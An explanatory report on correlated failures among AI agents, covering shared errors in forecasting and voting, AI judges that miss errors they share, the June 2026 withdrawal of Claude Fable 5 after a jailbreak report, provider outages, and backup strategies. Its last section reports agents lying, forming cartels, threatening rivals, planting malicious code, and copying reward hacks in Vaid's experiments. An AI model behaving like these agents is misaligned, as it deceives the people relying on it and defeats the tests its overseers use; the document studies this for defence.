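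Models also make similar errors when they forecast real-world events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation was just as high after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

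Spiro contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The comparison needs care, because every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and independently name numbers between 40% and 60% would both be about 50 points too low whenever the event happens and about 50 points too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even though their forecasts were unrelated. The three models therefore probably overlap less than their average pairwise correlation of 0.77 suggests. However, all three overestimated the chance of "yes", and measuring them against the same outcome doesn't explain that shared bias.

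Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the human forecasts moved towards the truth, but Spiro detected no additional movement towards the models' answers. The test could easily have missed a small effect. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and they were far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

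None of these correlations requires the models to communicate, unlike cheating that one agent learns from another. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, found that models agreed although each was queried separately. However, nearly all the measurements concern single answers, often to multiple-choice questions. An agent that books a flight takes many steps and uses tools and data that differ from one product to another. Those differences may make failures less alike, but researchers have not yet measured this on a comparable scale.

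### How many independent agents?

A correlation is hard to interpret by itself. One can turn it into a more useful number by asking how many fully independent agents would be as informative as a given group. Suppose there are N agents, the error of each has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters), and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

Var = (1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

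The term Nσ² comes from the agents' individual errors, and the term with ρ comes from the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. For n independent agents the pair terms vanish and the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of agents:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten agents count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ, and adding more agents cannot raise it above that limit.

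*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to agents that bet on the answers to questions. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a collective estimate of its probability. The estimate works best when traders make different mistakes. The study tested four small open-weight models and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, so ten such agents count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents count as about 2.2.

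The market results fit the formula. A market of ten agents running the same model chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. Accuracy stayed roughly flat as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. By this measure, a company gains little accuracy by paying for 40 copies of an agent to check a decision instead of one.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference tuning, a stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. When they compared the same model before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. They argue that tuning concentrates a model's output on a few favoured answers, so separate runs are more likely to give the same one. Developers use this tuning to make models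 more helpful, so they can't simply leave it out.

The exact figures may not apply to the agents people use now. The models were far smaller than leading ones, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions that many models may have learned from the same web pages. The formula also describes a simple average, whereas a market gives more weight to agents with more money.

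Voting has the same limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote gives the wrong answer when most of the models share a mistake.

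### When models judge other models

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, because people are too slow and expensive to read everything agents produce. An AI judge may grade answers, approve an agent's next step or flag suspicious behaviour. Its value depends on catching the first model's errors. Suppose a company has one agent pay invoices and another review the payments. If a forged invoice exploits a weakness that both agents share, the second agent will approve the payment, and the company's records will show two successful checks.

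Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of resemblance that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. The basic measure takes the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that is possible:

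κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models in fact match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. CAPA, the researchers' version of κ, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Accuracy explains part of this, since capable judges resemble other capable models, which deserve high marks. But the link remained for every judge after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice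 version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Kim and colleagues describe how a model that judges other models can misgrade them when it compares their answers with its own. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and marks down a correct answer if its own is wrong. This makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. It is a particular problem for oversight, because the agents that most need checking may be more capable than the judge.

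Using a judge from another company only partly helps. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, matching each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. They also found that when a weaker model labelled examples to train a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had previously made different mistakes.

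A panel of AI judges may be little better than a single judge if its members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators on these questions was 5.8. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and the best member beat the panel on two other sets of questions. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously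 wrong.

Using a different kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, and found that both made errors in the same places. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when the researchers allowed them more effort.

A supervisor can mistake shared failure for confirmation. *Scaling Sameness*, a guide from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." It advises companies to treat unanimous agreement on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning, and to include checks that work by other means, such as human review and fixed rules. In the invoice example, a rule that blocks payments to any new bank account until someone telephones the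 supplier would work however similar the two agents were.

### Does the agreement only reflect hard questions?

Some researchers doubt that these measurements show monoculture at all. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that agreement can only be "too much" relative to a baseline, which the analyst chooses. Garg and Raghavan are well placed to object, since Garg worked on the comparison of 350 models and Raghavan on the theorem about hiring.

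Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unconnected models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each half. Each model's overall accuracy is 50%, so a baseline that uses only overall accuracy would predict that they match on 50% of questions. They actually match on 82%, and the correlation of their errors is 0.64. By the formula above, ten such models would count as about 1.5 independent ones, although they share nothing except the test.

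Jo and colleagues reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to every answer option, so it could also allow for unusually tempting wrong options. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, a complex enough baseline will make the models look independent, so an analyst who keeps adding explanations will always make the apparent monoculture disappear.

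However, the same paper shows why a low estimate can be misleading. The method has to judge how difficult each question is from the models' own answers. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question, and the excess agreement shrank to noise. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared are alike. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data cannot settle the question. They still find some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, where the models cluster more by origin than by accuracy or subject strengths.

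Two other results suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much the human annotators disagreed, not from the models' own errors. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions. People and models may find different things hard, so difficulty could still play a larger role. Begin and colleagues gave the same kind of questions to models before and after preference tuning. The correlation rose after tuning, which a fixed level of difficulty cannot easily explain.

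How much the objection matters depends on what one wants to know. A hospital that relies on five agents to catch a dosing error needs to know how often all five will miss it, whether the cause is a shared model or a hard case. The cause matters when the hospital chooses a remedy. Using different models should help if the agents fail together because they share training data or tuning, but if the case would defeat any model, the hospital needs better information or a person with other knowledge. A regulator who wants to know whether concentration has made failures more alike would learn most from comparing the agents with the people or older systems they replaced, but few of these studies do so.

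### Making agents differ

Companies can get some diversity from the models they already have. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents that ran on one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between the agents' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy, and the effective number of agents rose from about 1.6 to 2.1. Making the model's output more random lowered the correlation by a similar amount but also reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Combining two different models worked slightly better than assigning roles, but requires a company to buy and maintain both.

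Choosing the models for their diversity also helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected this way with other groups of similar ability. When each group answered by majority vote, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests and more correct answers on nine. The gains were mostly modest, such as 9.0 wrong answers per 100 instead of 9.9 on one widely used test. For every 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers but left 5.5 more questions unanswered. That may be a good trade-off for an agent that can stop and ask a person.

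These methods work with finished models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer can train several models on the same data so that they rarely all fail the same person. They show that the answer depends on the source of the error. If a model fails someone because of random choices made in training, such as its starting values, retraining it with new ones may well give a different result. If the data contain no useful information about that person, retraining will usually reproduce the failure.

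Their positive result concerns algorithms that are replicable. For such an algorithm, once the random choices are fixed, two different samples of data will almost always lead to the same prediction about a given person. It may seem odd that consistency should produce diversity. But if the sample hardly affects the prediction, any remaining mistakes must come mostly from the random choices, and the developer can make those afresh for each model. Let q be the probability that one model fails a particular person, with q below one half, and let r be the probability that two samples lead to different predictions about her. Then the probability that k models trained on the same data all fail her is at most

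(2q + √r)<sup>k</sup>

and this holds for at least a share 1 − √r of the samples a developer might draw. For example, if q is 0.2 and r is 0.01, five models will all fail her with a probability of at most 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, compared with 20% for a single model. The guarantee covers at least 90% of samples.

However, replicability requires a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/r². Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical in most cases to split the data and train each model on a separate part. The models' errors are then independent, so five models that each fail a person with probability 0.2 will all fail that person only about 0.03% of the time. But each model has less data to learn from, so if the total amount of data is fixed, each will be somewhat less accurate.

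No training method can supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual career history. A random sample of 100 qualified applicants has a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject such applicants, regardless of how many models there are or how the developer varies the training. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a sample of about 460. Cohen and colleagues prove that some extra data of this kind is necessary in the worst case, and that the amount grows with the logarithm of the desired reliability.

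The theorems apply to yes-or-no predictions and do not settle what happens when models share a pretrained foundation, as many agents do. The calculation also assumes that the records are a random sample of the whole population. If a source leaves out the unusual careers, a larger sample from it will too, and the developer has to find a different source.

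## What happens when a major provider is cut off?

A company whose agents all run on one provider's models can lose them all at once through a technical fault, a dispute or a government order. On 12 June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. They returned almost three weeks later.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

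Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

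Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It disabled the models for everyone late that evening.

The letter cited national security without giving details, so the public account of the government's reasons comes mostly from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, cloud supplier and competitor. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The worry was reasonable, because a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos's abilities would have given them to anyone with a Fable account.

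Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow and gave users no unusual capabilities. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over flaws this small would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

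Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that outside opinion was divided. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or taking an extreme view of national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

The government let a limited set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day about "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls this the start of a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

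Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

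### What customers lost

The Glasswing partners had the clearest loss. For at least two weeks, an order meant to prevent cyberattacks left these defenders without a tool for finding weaknesses in software. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the United States and abroad.

The evidence about Fable's ordinary users is thinner. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that some British business owners posted about disruption, and that companies that had begun to build Fable into their work probably had to return to earlier models. Much of the article gives the views of Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo and would gain if customers left American suppliers. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns,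 a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. None of these accounts gives figures for failed tasks or lost revenue.

Fable also came back slightly changed. Besides the extra false alarms, some users complained within days that it performed worse than before, though their complaints don't prove that it did. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer for its return than Anthropic's direct customers.

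The case is a limited test of what happens when a provider disappears. Fable was three days old, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Customers lost Anthropic's best model, but Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available, so they could switch without changing accounts. Losing every Claude model after a year of building agents around them would have been much harder.

Even so, the episode shows that customers may get no warning, and that an order aimed at some users can cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies are especially exposed if their software switches to the newest model automatically. Some of these companies could have come to depend on Fable without deciding to.

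### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over contract terms. It let the US military use Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered it removed as soon as practical and within 180 days. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

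Anthropic went to two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

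By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

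Lin's ruling remained in effect, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude under the law that the Washington court had considered. On 13 October, Anthropic asked that court to reconsider. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The Pentagon's stated fear applies to any customer, since every provider can change the model its customers' agents run on. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude, whereas Fable's users had a few hours. A provider can also become unusable for legal reasons even while its systems are working. A defence contractor that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT had to find another backup for its Pentagon work.

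### Outages that reach several providers

Technical faults usually last hours rather than weeks, but one fault can affect several competitors at once. On 20 October 2025, an error in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database in Virginia disrupted Amazon's cloud for about 15 hours. The outage affected services as different as Snapchat, Lloyds Bank and the search agent Perplexity.

A month later, on 18 November, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, and the rest within six. Many users could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude during the outage. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and train their own models, but someone who kept one assistant as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

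ChatGPT outages may already affect financial markets. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that links these outages to changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This is only a statistical association, but it suggests that enough investors relied on ChatGPT for its absence to show up in trading data.

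### Why sensible choices can make a system fragile

Financial authorities watch shared suppliers especially closely because a bank's failure can harm people who have never dealt with it. *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (IMF, May 2026) warned of correlated failures in payments and other financial services. It focused mainly on attackers who use AI to find flaws in widely used software faster than banks can repair them, but the same reasoning applies to accidents at a shared supplier.

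In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note published in June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that a small number of AI and cloud companies could become single points of failure. A fault at one of them might cause a "common-mode failure", in which many institutions stop working for the same reason. They cite the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the system through which euro-area banks settle payments, as evidence that operational faults can spill into core markets.

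The danger these warnings describe is plausible but has not been measured. The FSB noted in October 2025 that financial firms seemed to make little use of generative AI in critical functions. It also found that supervisors knew too little, since fewer than half of the authorities it surveyed collected data on AI every year. The FSB stresses that large suppliers often make a bank more secure, and that having too many suppliers may make a bank's systems too complex to manage.

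Banks may therefore be right to choose the same supplier, even if the result is bad for the system. Suppose ten banks each run their own computers, which are down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. A cloud company then offers them computers that are down only 0.2% of the time. All ten switch, and each bank's downtime falls by 80%. But the banks, which would almost never all have been down at once before, are now all down together 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year. During those hours, a customer whose card fails can't use an account at another bank instead.

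Before the 2008 financial crisis, each bank spread its risks by buying a mixture of assets and new financial instruments, which looked prudent for that bank. But many banks ended up with similar holdings, so they suffered losses at the same time. Hardly anyone had considered how this would affect the whole system. A supervisor who checks banks one at a time could make the same mistake with AI by approving ten banks' contracts with the same provider because each contract is sensible on its own.

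### How much does a second provider help?

A company can protect itself by paying for two providers and switching when one fails. How much this helps depends mostly on how often they fail for the same reason. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

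Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a common cause, such as a fault in a network that both use. Both are then down for that 0.1% of the time. Each is also down for another 0.9% of the time for reasons of its own, and these periods overlap by chance 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year, roughly eleven times as much as with independent failures. In general, if each provider is down for a fraction p of the time and a share β of that has a common cause, the fraction of time when both are down is

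P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

For three providers that all share the common cause, the square becomes a cube.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two providers both down, per year | Three providers all down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 5% | 5.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 44.0 hours | 43.8 hours |

With a 10% common share, adding a third provider reduces downtime by only about 40 minutes a year. Halving the common share reduces it by more than four hours, with only two contracts. The company is therefore better off with a second provider that differs from the first in its cloud, network and legal jurisdiction than with several similar ones.

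The 10% is an assumption, and the true share will differ between pairs of providers. An annual average also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. Fable was unavailable for almost 19 days, about as long as a provider that is down 1% of the time would be over five years. Many businesses that could survive that much downtime spread over short outages could not survive it all at once.

### Backup providers and the contracts behind them

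Many companies already have the software they need to switch models. This software, called a router, sends each request to one of several models and can use another if the first stops responding. Res Publica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum*, by Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, explains that companies adopted routers to save money. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, cut the cost of general queries by more than 85%, and of hard reasoning problems by 35–45%, by splitting them between a powerful model and a cheaper one. However, those savings come from using the powerful model less. A company that wants a backup for its most difficult work needs a second powerful model and has to pay to test it.

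Switching models is harder for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may stop halfway through a task. Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's flight and buys a new one, but its model goes offline before the agent records the purchase. The backup model may then buy a second ticket. A company using agents therefore has to store their progress where both models can read it, and test every tool with both. Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to check, before they reroute work, whether the replacement is consistent with their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any industry requirements. A bank that starts these checks during an outage may not finish before the outage ends.

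In June 2026 a backup from another US provider would have been enough, since the order covered only two Anthropic models. That backup would not have helped against an order to all US providers, and may not help when both providers depend on the same cloud or network. The router can also become a shared point of failure. OpenRouter, a US company, handles about 100 trillion tokens a month, although companies can use open-source tools to run a router on their own machines. If a large provider fails, its customers may all turn within minutes to the same rival, which may not have enough computers to serve them. Even a working backup may repeat the first model's mistakes, since models' errors are correlated.

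Contracts can make it faster to leave a provider. A customer can ask for notice before a model disappears, for its data in a form that another provider can use, for help during the move, and for the right to stop paying when the service stops. Getting these terms takes money or bargaining power, and a small firm usually has to accept the provider's standard contract. Boost complains that British companies face high fees for moving data out of American clouds and also have to rebuild software designed for one of them. A contract also can't oblige a provider to disobey its government. Greenberg Traurig suggests also checking whether a supplier might keep sending a customer's requests to a model the government has suspended.

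### Open-weight models in reserve

A downloaded open-weight model gives stronger protection against a cut-off, since its developer cannot recall it. A company could run routine work on it every day and move urgent work to it when its main provider fails. Daily use also keeps the backup tested. Machines kept only for emergencies would sit idle 99% of the time if the provider were down 1% of the time.

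The company also needs staff who can run and secure the model, and its hardest work may suffer because open models lag behind the best closed ones. As a compromise, the company can let the agent do less during an outage, such as drafting payments for people to approve.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which creates other political risks. Allison and Rugova think Chinese models are unlikely to be acceptable for sensitive European work, and Chandler reports that the US government has considered blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. A ban could not erase existing copies, but it could make using them illegal for some companies. Open models also run mostly on Nvidia's chips, and often in the same large clouds as closed models, so a company that rents its backup computers from Amazon could still lose access to them in an Amazon outage.

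### National and regional capacity

After the June order, politicians in Europe renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data that a foreign government cannot cut off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, and urged Europe to build up its own computing power, models and talent. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package of measures that aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, although Nolan reports that the Commission has not settled how to finance it. One of the proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

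Europe is starting far behind the United States. It has just under 5% of the world's large clusters of AI chips, compared with about 74% in the United States, and its companies pay roughly twice as much for electricity. US organisations produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, and European ones only a handful. Britain has announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, but according to Boost, the British government spends 90% of its cloud budget with large American companies.

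The proposed act would sort public work by sensitivity and require the most sensitive work to run entirely on European technology. Res Publica argues that if European models remain weaker at cybersecurity, the most sensitive systems would be safer from an American order but have the weakest defences against hackers. Critics also object that the act would do little, since only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

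Some proposals cost less. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, suggests that Europe develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match American ones. Allison and Rugova favour public funding for open-source models and for systems that can switch between providers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Pooling would share the cost, but each data centre would still be subject to its host country's government.

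Regional capacity would leave other dependencies in place. European data centres would still need chips from abroad, and some "sovereign" projects rely on American partners. The French defence company Thales, for example, is developing a sovereign cloud for Germany with Google. A successful European provider could also become a common cause of failure. If every French ministry, hospital and bank ran its agents on one national model, a single faulty update could disable all of those agents at once, even though Washington could not switch them off.

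## How does misbehaviour spread among agents?

A faulty update can switch agents off, but it can also leave them running and doing the wrong thing, such as leaking a customer's files or faking a test result. Such misbehaviour can reach many agents through flaws shared by copies of a model, through agents' influence on one another, or through a compromised tool that many agents use.

### Copies, colleagues and shared tools

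Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude models often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run businesses. Every copy had the same training, so the agents could share this flaw without learning it from one another.

Agents that work together can pass on misbehaviour that their underlying model rarely shows by itself. Google DeepMind researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that fake solutions then spread through the agents' shared library to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, although no person had told them about the cheating.

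A compromised tool can make an agent misbehave even if its model is sound and no other agent has contacted it. In July 2026, an agent in a British government test tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. If the project's maintainers had accepted the code, it could have affected any person or agent using the software. A malicious add-on in an agent marketplace would work the same way.

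These routes can also combine. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, could trigger the same misbehaviour in every copy of a model that reads it.

### Experiments on copied cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how readily agents copy one another's cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on five OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the design, predictions and analysis before collecting the data.

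Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by making it return the wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

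Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat labelled as accepted.

That contrast may exaggerate the effect of the record, because some problems are probably easier to cheat on and their records would contain more accepted cheats. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied only their number. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% for a second model, and from 17% to 58% for a third. The main model's rate was probably high to begin with because agents received a single sentence saying that code passing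 the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents that received this sentence cheated without seeing anyone else's work.

An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works and gives them a sign that the system tolerates it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the sign matters, but most agents still copied the method. An AI reviewer also gave only partial protection. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well.

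Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated. The same warning about an accepted cheat left the rate at 82%. A warning written as a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect. When the cheat had no label and the team's record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one chat warning and 2 after two.

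Cheating carried over to new tasks, but mostly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A company could remove much of the effect by starting a new conversation, as long as the cheat is not carried over in a shared file or memory.

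Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Every network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. On the other problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

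The planted cheater cannot explain all the cheating on the first problem. Each network had 191 agents whose behaviour Vaid had not fixed in advance, so the 11% that cheated were about 21 agents, but only the planted cheater's six neighbours could see its code in the first of those rounds. Some of the others may have cheated after seeing honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated when six honest teammates had failed the test, compared with 0% when the record was empty.

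These experiments show that contact with other agents can change an agent's behaviour even when its model stays the same, so a provider that tests agents only one at a time may miss the problem. But the experiments cannot show how often misbehaviour spreads among the agents companies use, because every task had a faulty test, most of the first cheats were planted, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The DeepMind agents found their cheat without help, which makes it more plausible that misbehaviour can spread this way outside Vaid's design, although they were also part of an experiment.

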